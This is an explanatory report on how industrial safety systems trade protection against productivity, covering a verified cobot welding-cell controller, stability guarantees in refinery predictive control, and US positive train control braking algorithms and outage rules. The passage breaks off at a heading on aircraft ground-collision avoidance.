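Power and force limiting avoids many of these stops because it allows a person to come close, but it often makes the robot slower. The possible injury depends on which part of the body the robot hits and whether it can pin that part against something. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes the usual practice as choosing one constant speed, low enough for whichever possible collision at that workplace has the strictest limit. If the robot could trap a hand during one short movement, it has to make all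 its other movements slowly too, even when nobody is there.

### A verified controller for a welding cell

In *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration* (2022), Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues from York and Sheffield tried to make safety stops less disruptive by giving the controller more ways to respond. They based their work on a real robot cell at a UK company, where an operator exchanges workpieces with a robot arm across a workbench and the arm takes them to a spot welder. A laser range finder slows or stops the machinery when someone approaches the welder, and a light barrier stops active machinery when someone reaches across the bench.

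The team designed the new controller in four steps:

1. They modelled the cell as a Markov decision process, which lists the states that the operator, robot and welder can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of what follows.
2. For each hazard, they listed possible responses, such as cutting the power, limiting the robot's force or telling the operator to leave, and the conditions for resuming work.
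3. They used a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how likely a model is to reach given states, together with a search program. These compared combinations of responses by productivity, risk and nuisance to the operator, subject to requirements such as responding to a hazard in time.
4. They translated the chosen controller into code and tested it in a digital twin, a simulation that reproduces the cell.

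One version of the model gave these results, in the model's own units:

| When operator and robot share the bench | When someone enters the guarded area | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power | Cut power | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit force | Cut power | 44.75 | 9 |
| Limit force | Monitor speed and separation | 51.42 | 68 |
| No safety controller | No safety controller | 64.19 | 291 |

Cutting the power every time reduced output by 42% compared with a cell that had no safety controller. The most productive controller reduced it by 20%. (The text of the paper gives 25%, but that is how much more the uncontrolled cell produces than the controlled one.) No factory could responsibly run the uncontrolled cell, so it is more useful to compare controllers with cutting the power every time. By that comparison, the most productive controller raised output by 39%. A middle option, which limits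 force at the bench but still cuts the power when someone enters, raised output by 21% and added very little risk.

The controller was verified only for stated properties of a model with estimated probabilities, so accidents are still possible. In another version of the model, the controller raised the average probability of avoiding an accident from 87% to 97%, but from the most dangerous state the probability was 63% with or without it.

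In 100 randomised runs of the digital twin, the controller detected and handled every hazard, and the cell resumed work each time. Gleirscher and colleagues then added a second operator, who walked up to the welder while the first reached across the bench. The model allowed for only one operator. The controller responded correctly to the first, but did not warn the second or switch off the welder.

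The team did not test the controller on the physical robot because pandemic restrictions kept them out of the laboratory. The results show what more selective responses might save, but not whether a factory would adopt such a controller or whether its workers would interfere with it.

### How factories use cobots

The evidence that companies give up robots' collaborative modes is thin. *Leichtbauroboter in der manuellen Montage* (Bender, Braun and colleagues, 2016), a German report on the first companies to use lightweight robots in manual assembly, says that almost all the robots seen in series production were behind fences, except in individual car plants. Robot makers, dealers and integrators did not report extensive fenceless installations either. The observation is ten years old and covers robots in general, many of which may never have had a collaborative mode.

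Michaelis, Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues interviewed nine experts for *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* (2020), noting that little was known about how manufacturers use cobots. Nine interviews can reveal reasons and problems, but not how common any practice is.

A larger survey, Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), covered 203 industry experts across Europe in winter 2024. Its headline figure is that 71% were already deploying stationary cobots, but that includes pilot tests, and the chart for it shows answers to a question about how likely a facility was to invest in fenceless robots within two years. Among participants with risk assessment experience, 53% found current safety technology inadequate for fenceless robots, partly because of its cost and its limited ability to sense its surroundings. More than 40% of participants reported using measures such as laser scanners,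 light curtains and limits on the robot's space. Fraunhofer IPA gives no figure for how many cobots run behind fences, at permanently reduced speed or with the collaborative mode switched off.

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* states that lower efficiency makes people less willing to accept human-robot collaboration. This is plausible and fits the integrators' complaints, but the paper offers it as a reason for the research rather than as a finding. The evidence supports the conclusion that slowing and stopping reduce efficiency enough for the people who build these cells to complain, but it does not show that factories often abandon the collaborative mode.

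A factory that puts a cobot behind a fence gives up the shared work that is much of the reason for buying one, though its protection may be no weaker. If the fence has an interlocked gate, the factory also goes back to a kind of safeguard that workers bypass far more often than light barriers, according to the DGUV survey.

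## Stability guarantees that process industries left out

Oil refineries and chemical plants are the largest users of model predictive control, in which a computer uses a mathematical model to repeatedly plan a plant's next moves. Such a controller can come with a proof of stability, meaning the plant will settle at its target instead of drifting or swinging away. The proof depends on conditions that apply at the end of each plan, but the controllers in most plants omit these conditions.

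Industry was using model predictive control before academics worked out a stabilising version that could also handle limits on valves and temperatures. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) dates Shell Oil's first application to 1973, and the stabilising version came only in the 1990s. By then the method was established, and the firms never adopted the guarantee.

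### How the controller plans

A predictive controller in a refinery typically runs about once a minute, above simpler loops that move the valves every second. Each run goes as follows:

1. The controller reads the sensors and estimates the plant's state, x.
2. It uses the model, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), to predict how the plant would respond to a sequence of N moves, u(0) to u(N−1). N is the horizon.
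3. It searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. Each step adds a cost ℓ(x, u), which grows with the distance from the target and the size of the move. The sequence must also respect limits, such as a maximum temperature.
4. It applies only the first move.
5. At the next run, it measures again and makes a new plan.

Plants bought these controllers to reduce their safety margins. A process unit often makes the most money when it runs at several of its limits, and better control lets operators set targets closer to those limits without crossing them. In one of the first published applications, on a refinery distillation column, this was worth $150,000 a year in extra light product.

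### Why a plan can lead to a dead end

Suppose the car from the first section, which needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, is travelling at that speed 35 metres from the wall, and its controller plans 2 seconds ahead. Under full braking the car would travel 30 metres in that time, so the controller can find a plan that avoids the wall. But at the end of that plan the car is 5 metres from the wall, still moving at 10 metres per second, and needs 10 metres to stop. Even if the car brakes fully from the start, after about 0.6 seconds the controller can no longer find a plan that avoids the wall.

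The property this controller lacks is recursive feasibility, which means that if a permissible plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, sets out the usual way to secure both this and stability. The designer adds two things to the planning problem:

- A terminal constraint requires the plan to end inside a set X_f around the target. The set must be control invariant, meaning that some simple controller κ could keep the plant inside it, and within all limits, for ever.
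- A terminal cost, V_f, stands for everything that happens after the plan ends. Inside X_f it must satisfy V_f(next state) + ℓ(x, κ(x)) ≤ V_f(x), so a step under κ lowers the terminal cost by at least what the step itself costs.

The proof then compares each plan with the next. After the controller applies the first move, the other N−1 moves are still permissible, and κ can supply one more that keeps the end of the plan inside X_f. So a permissible plan exists at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every later one. The extended plan has a lower total cost than the old one, by at least the cost of the move already made, because the added move lowers V_f by at least its own cost. The best new plan has a cost no higher than the extended one. The total cost therefore falls at every step, and since it cannot fall below zero, the plant converges on its target.

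The simple controller κ resembles the fallback in a Simplex system, except that the plant may never use it; the proof requires only that it exist. The proof also assumes a perfect model. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of the Extended Infinite Horizon Model Predictive Control*, a 2024 paper on one such scheme, calls stability proved under this assumption "nominal stability" and reserves "robust stability" for results that allow for model errors.

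### How the conditions shrink the operating region

With a terminal constraint, the controller can work only from states that can reach X_f within N steps. From anywhere else it has no permissible plan, even if the plant is in no danger. The car at 20 metres per second shows how much depends on the choice of set and horizon:

| Length of plan | Condition at the end | Distances at which the controller finds a plan |
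|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | None | 30 m or more, though below 40 m a crash is unavoidable |
| 2 seconds | Car is standing still | None, even on an empty road |
| 2 seconds | Car could still stop in time | 40 m or more |
| 4 seconds | None | 40 m or more |

The second row shows the drawback of a badly chosen terminal set. The third row avoids this by using the largest possible set, which is easy to write down for the car. For linear models, *Stable MPC with maximal terminal sets and quadratic terminal costs* (2024) shows how to compute a terminal cost that is valid throughout the largest such set.

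Industrial problems can have hundreds of state variables and thousands of constraints. For problems of that size, according to Mayne, nobody can reliably compute the many-sided terminal sets common in the literature. Designers can make simplifying assumptions instead, but these are known to make the controller overly conservative (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*).

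### What the vendors sold

Qin and Badgwell collected data from eight vendors, starting in mid-1999. The vendors reported more than 4,600 applications, over twice as many as five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67% of those with a known industry. The total leaves out controllers that operating companies installed themselves, and each vendor decided what counted as one application, so it is only a rough guide to how widely plants used the method.

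The survey lists "lack of nominal stability" among the technology's limitations, and it found no product that made full use of the research on inherently stable designs. Engineers tuned each controller in simulation before switching it on. Qin and Badgwell point out that nobody can simulate every combination of limits the plant might reach. Even so, they report that practitioners did not consider stability a serious problem. Practitioners wanted to know which variables to control, when a model was good enough to stop testing the plant, and how to find the cause when a controller performed poorly.

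One leading product came close to having the guarantee. DMC-plus, from Aspen Technology, put a penalty on the last planned input if it differed from its steady target. With a large enough penalty and a stable process, this has roughly the effect of a terminal constraint. If the plan still ended far from the target, the controller turned itself off. Qin and Badgwell write that this "effectively provides nominal stability", which is hard to square with their general verdict that the products were not nominally stabilising. (Badgwell worked for Aspen Technology by the time the survey appeared.)

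### Mayne's defence and industry's reasons

Mayne, a control theorist at Imperial College London, published a defence of terminal conditions in 2013 and restates its main result in the 2015 paper. If a controller must keep the plant's state within hard limits and always be able to find a plan, its planning problem needs a control-invariant terminal constraint, either explicit or implicit. A constraint is implicit if the best plans satisfy it without being required to, for example because the designer allows only starting states from which those plans always end in X_f.

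Some theorists had argued for dropping the terminal constraint because industry doesn't use one. Mayne replies that process industries avoid all hard limits on the state, not just the terminal one. He says dropping the terminal constraint while keeping the other hard limits therefore "makes no sense". That combination brings back the car's problem in the first row of the table.

He gives a practical explanation for industry's choice. The real plant always differs from the model, so a disturbance can push it into a state from which no plan satisfies every hard limit. The optimiser then returns no answer, and the plant needs a separate recovery mechanism. Most products instead use soft limits on outputs such as temperature, which the controller may exceed at a penalty. If all limits on the state are soft, a plan always exists, but it may violate some of them. For example, a car with a soft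 limit at a wall might plan to hit the wall slowly.

Maintenance is another reason. Mayne observes that a car maker can have experts design one controller and then use it widely, while process plants are numerous and diverse, and the people who maintain their controllers are not control experts. Those people need to understand what the controller is doing. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues make a similar point in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, which has authors from Honeywell and Saudi Aramco. They write that many industries need better algorithms less than they need existing technology to be easier to use.

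### Loops in manual mode

In manual mode, the automatic loop is off and an operator sets a valve or a flow directly. This is process control's nearest equivalent to a bypassed interlock.

Commercial predictive controllers routinely have to handle the loss of inputs and measurements. When an operator disables an input, the controller stops planning moves for it and treats it as an outside disturbance. If a sensor fails, DMC-plus and Honeywell's RMPCT use the model's predicted value instead, unless the measurement is critical, in which case they shut off immediately.

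These changes make a terminal constraint harder to maintain, because a terminal set computed for a plant with every valve available may not be invariant once one valve is switched to manual. Shell's engineers reported good results on problems with up to 12 inputs. If each input can be on or off, 12 inputs give 4,096 combinations, and in principle each combination would need its own terminal set. Qin and Badgwell describe an application with 283 inputs, which would have far more combinations.

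The vendors counted installations, not hours in service. A controller that operators switched off after a month would still be included in the 4,600, so the total cannot show how often plants gave up on predictive control after buying it.

### What control engineers say about uptake

In March 2018, the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked members of its Industry Committee which control technologies had a high impact in practice. *Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 66 of the 77 members. Two of the technologies, PID control and robust control, are useful to compare with predictive control. A PID controller is a simple loop that adjusts one input according to the current error in one measurement, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Robust control is a family of methods for designing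 a controller that provably stays stable for every plant within a stated range of uncertainty.

| | PID | Predictive control | Robust control |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact now, all 66 respondents | 91% | 62% | 26% |
| Low or no impact now, all respondents | 0% | 11% | 35% |
| High impact expected in future, all respondents | 78% | 85% | 42% |
| High impact now, process industries (34 respondents) | not given | 59% | 9% |
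| High impact now, aerospace (14 respondents) | not given | 64% | 36% |
| High impact now, automotive (10 respondents) | not given | 60% | 10% |

The figures for low or no impact across all respondents come from a presentation by IFAC (2018). Samad published a similar survey of 23 respondents in 2017, with similar results.

These are opinions of committee members, not counts of controllers, and the groups are small. The 9% for robust control in process industries represents three people, and the 36% in aerospace represents five. Samad and colleagues suspect that many respondents were unaware of successful applications, since several committee members knew of some that companies had never published. The survey also didn't separate predictive controllers with a stability proof from those without one.

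Even with those reservations, the method designed mainly to provide a guarantee ranks well below two that industry mostly uses without one. Part of the reason may be that the guarantee reduces performance. Holicki, Scherer and Trimpe (2020) explain in *Controller Design via Experimental Exploration with Robustness Guarantees* that far fewer controllers typically stabilise every plant in the range than stabilise the real one. The best controller in the smaller group may perform worse than the best in the larger group, and they call the difference the "price to-be-paid for safety".

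PID also has advantages unrelated to guarantees. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) says it succeeded in process control because it works reasonably well in most applications, generally needs no process model, and is fairly easy to tune. On similar grounds, Skogestad (2023) disputes the view that predictive control can solve all control problems and defends the combinations of simple elements, such as cascaded loops and selectors, that industry already uses. Engineers may therefore have passed over robust control because it was complicated, whether or not it was also conservative.

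### Whether the guarantee had become redundant

The omission may have made little difference to the plants. Qin and Badgwell report that engineers generally set the prediction horizon long enough to cover the full effect of every planned move. In the car example, this corresponds to the 4-second plan, which accepts exactly the same distances as the 2-second plan with the best terminal set. Many refinery units also settle without intervention, and the models in DMC-plus and another product, HIECON, were designed for such processes. For a plant like that, with soft limits and a long horizon, the terminal constraint would rarely change what the controller does.

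Theory partly supports this reading. Mayne accepts that a sufficiently long horizon can secure stability without terminal conditions, but it is hard to know how long is sufficient. At 30 metres per second, the car needs 90 metres to stop, but a 4-second plan with no end condition would accept a distance of 80 metres. *A missing link between nonlinear MPC schemes with guaranteed stability* (Schulze Darup and Cannon, 2015) shows that a designer can calculate a suitable horizon from a terminal set and cost, and then run the controller without them. An engineer who instead sets the horizon by how long the plant takes to settle may well get a stable controller, but has not proved that it is stable.

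A nominal proof would also not have addressed the main worry at the plants, which was model error. Plant models come from test data and become less accurate as equipment and catalysts age, while nominal stability assumes a perfect model. In 2003, only Honeywell's product automatically used estimates of model error in its tuning. Qin and Badgwell expected proofs of robust stability to reach commercial products eventually and to save much of the time engineers spent on tuning and simulation. Twelve years later, Mayne judged some proposals for robust predictive control too complex and computationally demanding for process plants.

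A stability guarantee would still have been useful. Qin and Badgwell found that tuning for stable operation near the limits could be difficult even with a perfect model. They also say control was often poor for noisy processes that don't settle by themselves, such as a tank whose level keeps rising while more flows in than out. The practitioners' view that stability was not a serious problem is based on their impressions rather than a record of incidents.

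The omission was tolerable largely because of the controller's surroundings. Simple loops run beneath it, and the standard for chemical plants recommends a separate safety system, so the predictive controller is not the last protection against an explosion. Samad and colleagues add that each process controller is built for one site, where an engineer can watch and retune it. A controller in a car or a medical implant may have hundreds of thousands of copies, and correcting it means a recall, so its maker has much more reason to make sure beforehand that it works.

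Recent theory has moved towards what plants already do. Perez and colleagues drop the terminal constraint and the separately designed terminal cost. Instead, they extend the N-step plan by M steps and multiply the cost of those extra steps by a weight, λ. Let Ω be a region around the target from which an M-step plan costs at most β, and let every step outside Ω cost at least d. They show that if the best plan is outside Ω at step N, it was also outside Ω at every earlier step, so it must cost more than Nd + λβ. If the best plan from the current state costs no more than that, it must therefore reach Ω by step N, although no constraint requires it to, and the usual proof of stability and continued feasibility applies.

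Raising λ enlarges the certified region, and a large enough λ brings in any given state from which the plant can reach a set neighbourhood of the target within N steps. This addresses both the shrunken operating region and the work of designing terminal conditions. The method still requires a perfect model and a large enough M for the theory to apply. Perez and colleagues illustrate it on a simple numerical example, not a real plant.

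## Automatic train braking on US railways

Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train automatically when its crew is about to break certain limits. Federal law requires the larger American railways to use it on main lines with regular passenger services and on busy lines that carry the most toxic cargoes. Early versions braked so soon that they interfered with normal running. Process plants could leave out an inconvenient guarantee because nobody required it, but the railways had to keep PTC, so engineers had to find out how much of its safety margin was unnecessary.

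Some driverless metros run on software that engineers have proved correct. PTC braking is certified instead, on evidence from simulations and test runs.

### How the system decides when to brake

A train has permission to travel only as far as a certain point on the line, the limit of its authority. If the crew fails to stop there, PTC has to do it for them. Brosseau, Moore Ede and colleagues (2013), in *Development of an Operationally Efficient PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithm for Freight Trains*, a study for the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the national rail safety regulator, describe the process:

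1. The computer on the locomotive receives the limit, which becomes the target, and tracks the train's position and speed.
2. It estimates the forces that would act on the train if the brakes came on now, and works out the speed and position a moment later. It repeats this until the predicted speed is zero, which gives the stopping distance.
3. It adds a safety margin, the target offset, to cover errors in the prediction.
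4. If the total reaches past the target, it applies the brakes. Engineers call this a penalty application. The driver gets a warning first.

The second step is difficult for freight trains. Their air brakes apply when a drop in pressure reaches them through a pipe from the locomotive. In simulations of a 100-car train with locomotives only at the front, the brakes took 70 seconds to reach full force on every car. The stopping distance also depends on loads, brake wear, valve types and temperature, and the computer has data on only some of these.

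A proof like the one for the car in the first section would need a braking rate that every train is sure to achieve. Brosseau and colleagues write that nobody can give the computer everything it needs to predict the stopping distance with certainty. A proof would therefore have to assume nearly the worst possible train on every approach, and the early algorithms came close to doing that.

### Why early algorithms stopped trains too soon

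As a baseline, Brosseau and colleagues used an algorithm that the equipment supplier Wabtec had designed for an earlier programme, North American Joint Positive Train Control. The programme required 99.9995% of trains to stop before the target. The team found little documentation of where this number came from and no statistical justification for it.

Where the algorithm lacked information, it often assumed the worst. For example, it assumed that only 85% of a train's brakes worked. That is the legal minimum on the road, but a train must leave its terminal with all its brakes working, and crews rarely have to disable any on the way. The algorithm then added a target offset, although the offset was supposed to cover the same uncertainty. At a speed of V miles per hour, the offset in feet was:

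145 + 0.025V + 0.5188V²

The offset was about 980 feet at 40 miles per hour and 2,010 feet at 60. It depended only on speed, so a loaded train going downhill got the same offset as an empty one going uphill.

To measure the effect, the team ran simulated trains towards a target with nobody braking. They repeated each combination of train, speed and gradient 100 times, drawing car weights, brake forces, valve types and other properties at random from realistic ranges. When they checked the simulator against a real train, the simulated stopping distance was within 3.5% of the measured one in four of five tests. In the fifth, with a ten-car train, it was 15% too long.

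The baseline algorithm stopped 99.994% of the simulated trains before the target. It stopped 75.06% of them excessively short, which the study defines as more than 500 feet before the target from speeds below 30 miles per hour, or more than 1,200 feet from higher speeds. Even with these early stops, its estimated success rate was below the required 99.9995%.

The 75% indicates how early the system steps in, not the share of real trains that PTC stopped by mistake. In the simulations the crew never brakes, and the team chose the scenarios to cover a wide range of conditions rather than to match actual traffic. On real lines, early systems warned drivers before they would normally start to brake, and sometimes stopped trains unnecessarily. Drivers could avoid this only by slowing down sooner, which can reduce the number of trains a line can carry.

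### How reliable the braking had to be

Brosseau and colleagues replaced the unexplained requirement with one derived from a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must coincide to cause an accident. They used records from four large freight railways for 2007 and 2008. In those two years, crews ran past the limit of their authority 820 times, and 12 of these violations led to accidents. With PTC, the calculation for an average year goes like this:

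1. Crews miss the signals and would overrun the limit 410 times.
2. In 40% of these cases the driver also fails to respond to the PTC display, and in 20% of the remainder to the audible warning. That leaves about 33 cases in which the system has to brake.
3. If the braking fails to stop 0.5% of those trains in time, there is one overrun about every six years.
4. About 1.5% of overruns cause an accident, so there is one accident in 417 years.

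The same calculation gives very different results for other requirements:

| Share of trains that must stop before the target | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| No PTC | 2 months |
| 95% | 42 years |
| 99.5% | 417 years |
| 99.95% | 4,167 years |
| 99.9995% | 416,667 years |

The team recommended 99.5%, to be shown with 99% statistical confidence. Going from 417 years to 416,667 would prevent very few accidents, but the extra margin would affect trains every day.

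The weakest numbers in the tree are the 40% and 20%, which come from an analysis of only 27 accidents. The layer of protection analysis that chemical plants use would give no credit for a driver's response. Without that credit, the interval falls to 33 years, still a large improvement on two months. The tree also assumes that PTC is working and that crews miss signals no more often than before they had it. But it treats an overrun of a few feet as being as dangerous as any other violation, which probably overstates the risk.

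### Replacing assumptions with measurements

The new algorithm starts from a typical train of each type instead of the worst one, and uses the target offset to account for uncertainty. To size the offset, the team simulated 100 stops for each of 2,160 combinations of train, speed and gradient. They then calculated, for each combination, the distance between the average stopping point and the point that 99.5% of trains would not pass. A hundred runs are too few to observe a 1-in-200 event reliably, so they fitted a statistical curve to the longest stopping distances and extrapolated from it.

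They then fitted formulas to the results. For an empty train made up of one kind of car, the offset in feet is:

(0.326v − 1.358g + 0.000573W + 0.000103L − 0.891)²

Here v is the speed in miles per hour, g the gradient in per cent (negative downhill), W the weight of the cars in tons and L the train's length in feet. A 6,000-foot train weighing 3,000 tons gets about 210 feet on level track at 40 miles per hour, compared with 980 feet under the old formula.

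Other changes made the prediction more accurate. When the driver brakes during the journey, the algorithm measures how fast the pressure drop travels along the train and how strongly the train slows down, then uses these values in later predictions. In a field test with 40 loaded cars at 50 miles per hour, this moved the average stopping point from 573 feet before the target to 191 feet before it. The algorithm also accounts for trains with locomotives at both ends. These trains release air from both ends of the brake pipe, which shortens the stopping distance of a 135-car coal train at 50 miles per hour from about 5,200 feet to about 4,200.

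The railways' advisers expected an emergency-brake backup to help the most. Once a penalty application has started, the algorithm keeps calculating where the stronger emergency brake would stop the train, assuming only 90% of its expected force. It applies the emergency brake when the predicted stopping point reaches the target. The penalty application can then start later, because the backup covers the few trains that brake unusually badly. This resembles the switching logic in a Simplex system, with the emergency brake as the fallback.

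The backup also had problems. A normal penalty application empties the air pipe, but the emergency brake needs some pressure left in the pipe, so the team proposed stopping the reduction at half of full pressure. Some railway staff feared that emergency braking would derail trains, but simulations of the forces between cars did not show a higher risk. An earlier version of the backup, which relied on the train's measured deceleration, failed in one of four field tests where it was needed. The cars bunched up and disturbed the measurement, and the train stopped 120 feet past the target.

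### What the new algorithms gained and lost

The study tested its own final algorithm and two configurations of the one that Wabtec was developing for the major freight railways:

| Algorithm | Stopped before the target | Overran it | Stopped excessively short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.994% | 0.006% | 75.06% |
| Final, without the shortest trains | 98.91% | 1.09% | 8.24% |
| Final, all trains | 98.73% | 1.27% | 9.77% |
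| Wabtec, with brake force supplied | 99.03% | 0.97% | 32.31% |
| Wabtec, without it | 99.66% | 0.34% | 40.27% |

Excessive short stops fell sharply under the new algorithm for the types of train included in both tests, from 83.57% to 7.59% for trains made up of one kind of car and from 70.89% to 13.44% for mixed freight. The usual summary, a fall from 75.06% to 8.24%, leaves out three-car trains and locomotives running alone, where a probable error in the offset formula caused many overruns. Its baseline also lacks intermodal trains, which carry containers and trailers and did best under the new algorithm.

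A success rate of 98.91% means more than twice as many overruns as the 99.5% objective allows and about 180 times as many as the baseline. In the fault tree, this rate shortens the interval between accidents from 417 years to about 190. The overruns beyond the permitted 0.5% were mostly short. For intermodal trains, 99.5% stopped before a point 31 feet past the target. Brosseau and colleagues traced much of the problem to the offset for very short trains and to faulty measurements on long ones, and left the corrections to follow-up work.

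In one Wabtec configuration, a computer in the railway's office estimated each train's brake force from its records and sent the estimate to the locomotive. The braking algorithm used this better information to reduce its margin. Short stops fell from 40.27% to 32.31%, but overruns nearly tripled, and only the configuration without the estimate met the objective. Presumably the larger margin in that configuration also covered errors unrelated to brake force.

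The study's own algorithm had slightly more overruns than Wabtec's less cautious configuration but less than a third as many short stops. It measured the train's actual braking and accounted for dynamic braking, in which the locomotive's motors slow the train. Wabtec had not yet adopted these functions, and its algorithm was least efficient on steep downhill stretches, where drivers rely on dynamic braking. Changing the margin reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better measurement can reduce both, as long as the designer does not use the whole improvement to brake later.

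A short stop in these tests is also not necessarily a false intervention. In a few field runs, drivers braked normally with Wabtec's system on, and it never intervened.

Lowering the requirement from 99.9995% to 99.5% allowed more overruns in return for fewer early stops. The operators at Bayer had also wanted a safeguard to intervene less, but they bypassed it without anyone working out the risk. The railway engineers calculated the added risk beforehand, and their tests could show that the first version was too strict.

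### Passenger trains

Researchers later applied the same method to passenger services. In *Evaluation of PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithms for Passenger and Commuter Trains*, Dasher and Morrison (2020) again describe PTC braking as overly conservative. They built a baseline algorithm for others to improve, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Passenger Braking Algorithm Enhancement* reports that four modifications all outperformed it. The design objective remained 99.5%.

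Not every system in service benefited from this work. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Enhanced Automatic Train Control Braking Algorithm Research and Development* (2020) covers a different kind of PTC, which several commuter and regional railways had chosen. No simulated train overran its target, but 99.99% of freight trains stopped excessively short, as did 96% to 99% of passenger trains, depending on speed. The trains and scenarios differ from those in the 2013 study, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but this system looks at least as cautious as the algorithm that study was meant to replace.

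Part of the reason was that the formula for the minimum length of a track section also assumed a worst-case train. The research summary lists improvements that railways and suppliers "may consider". The law required them to have a PTC system but did not require it to be efficient.

### A law that made switching off expensive

In 2008, Congress required railroads to install automatic braking, known as positive train control (PTC). The requirement covered about 73,000 miles of track and had a deadline of the end of 2015, according to Progressive Railroading's *New Senate bill would reduce route miles requiring PTC installation* (2011). The Senate bill it describes would have cut the mileage, on the grounds that trains would soon carry toxic chemicals on at least 10,000 fewer route miles.

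Railways installed PTC slowly. According to Progressive Railroading's *FRA* (2018), it was running on 16% of the required freight mileage at the end of 2016 and about 56% a year later. Passenger railways had reached only 24% by then. In December 2020, the FRA announced that PTC was working on all 57,536 required route miles (Progressive Railroading's *FRA*, 2020).

The requirement may have discouraged a more useful design. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* describes a more extensive version that would also let railways run more trains and save fuel. No US railway was installing it, because of the extra cost and the difficulty of meeting the deadlines.

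If PTC fails or the crew cuts it out during a journey, the federal regulation *PTC system use and failures* (eCFR) allows the train to continue at reduced speed. On lines with ordinary block signals, the limit is 59 miles per hour for passenger trains, 49 for most freight trains, and 40 for freight trains carrying materials that are poisonous to inhale. On lines without such signals, the general limit is 40, or 30 for freight trains carrying those materials. If the equipment on the locomotive is at fault, the train may go no farther than the next place designated for repairing or exchanging it.

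A crew that disables PTC usually has to drive more slowly and report it, which gives crews a reason to leave it on. Factory workers often have the opposite incentive, because bypassing a guard door lets them finish the job faster.

### The 2024 proposal on outages

The rules are stricter for trains that have not yet left. If PTC fails to start before departure, the train generally may not run. A temporary exception to this rule expired at the end of 2022. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) reports in a proposed rule that PTC failed to start on approximately 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains in 2023. The agency also knew of eight outages that year that each affected several trains.

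The proposal would allow trains to run without PTC in three situations:

- An empty passenger train could travel to a depot to have its PTC equipment repaired or exchanged, under restrictions on speed, distance and other traffic.
- A railway could switch the system off for maintenance or construction if it justified the outage, analysed the risk and kept the outage as short and limited as possible.
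- After a failure that stopped PTC from starting on several trains, railways could keep running for 24 hours under the speed limits for failures during a journey. After that, trains would have to move at restricted speed, which means no more than 20 miles per hour and slow enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see.

The second stage in the last case was meant partly to make railways fix the fault quickly. Unions worried that more flexibility could reduce safety or delay repairs, while the trade associations of the large and small freight railways objected to the tighter limit. *AAR ASLRRA Comment on PTC Systems NPRM* (2025) argues that the existing speed limits already give railways a strong reason to make repairs quickly, and that any outage lasting over 24 hours probably has an unprecedented cause, which a tighter limit would not help anyone find. That is plausible for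 the repair itself, but railways also decide beforehand how much to spend on spare servers and staff, and the threat of a 20 mph limit could affect that decision.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had not adopted the proposal by 8 July 2026. The eCFR text of the regulation in force that day still contained the expired exception that the proposal would have replaced. The FRA's *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025) changed the positive train control rules in July 2025, but only to remove a duplicate report.

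The law bars railways from abandoning positive train control (PTC), but the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) decides case by case whether they may run without it temporarily, sometimes for days. When servers failed in Florida on 5 December 2025, the FRA let two railways run without PTC until the end of 8 December, with speed limits and other restrictions, according to a summary by PolicyRisk (2025). In February 2026, Chicago's commuter railway asked for permission to switch PTC off twice for network maintenance and new firewalls (FRA, 2026).

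### Crews who rely on PTC too much

In September 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration warned about collisions involving trains that should have been moving at restricted speed, a problem that neither better braking curves nor a ban on removal could solve. Its *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) lists seven such collisions between February 2024 and May 2026. The trains were travelling at 12 to 30 miles per hour when they hit something, and one of the collisions injured passengers and crew.

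When a train must move at restricted speed, the driver can use PTC in Restricted Mode. In many systems, PTC then enforces only the upper speed limit. It does not detect standing trains or wrongly set switches, so the crew must still watch the track and choose a safe speed. If they can see only 20 car lengths around a curve, the train must be able to stop in 10. A train going 19 miles per hour in fog can be under the enforced limit and still much too fast. The FRA found that some crews were treating the enforced limit as if it were the whole rule.

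The advisory is based on preliminary investigations and does not report how many of the seven crews were relying on PTC. Two of the trains were traveling at 27 and 30 mph, so trust in an enforced 20 mph limit cannot by itself explain those collisions. The advisory gives no accident rate from before PTC, so it does not show that PTC has made restricted-speed collisions more common.

It does cast doubt on the fault tree's assumption about crew errors, which was based on data from 2007 and 2008, before most trains had PTC. If drivers came to trust the system and missed ordinary signals twice as often, the estimated 417 years between accidents would fall to about 208, even if the braking worked as designed. The FRA recommends training crews on how visibility, weight and gradient affect stopping distance. It also recommends that railways test more crews as they follow other trains into occupied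 track, and check locomotive recordings and video where practicable.

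## Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft: a system pilots kept on

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands control back to the pilot. US Air Force F-16s have carried it since late 2014. Unlike American railways, which have to keep PTC on, fighter pilots can switch Auto GCAS off during a mission, but indirect evidence suggests that they leave it on. Its designers had ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing crashes.

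The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The pilot may have lost track of which way is up, become fixed on a target or passed out in a hard turn. A warning doesn't help a pilot who has passed out. Such a pilot is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

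### How the system decides to take over

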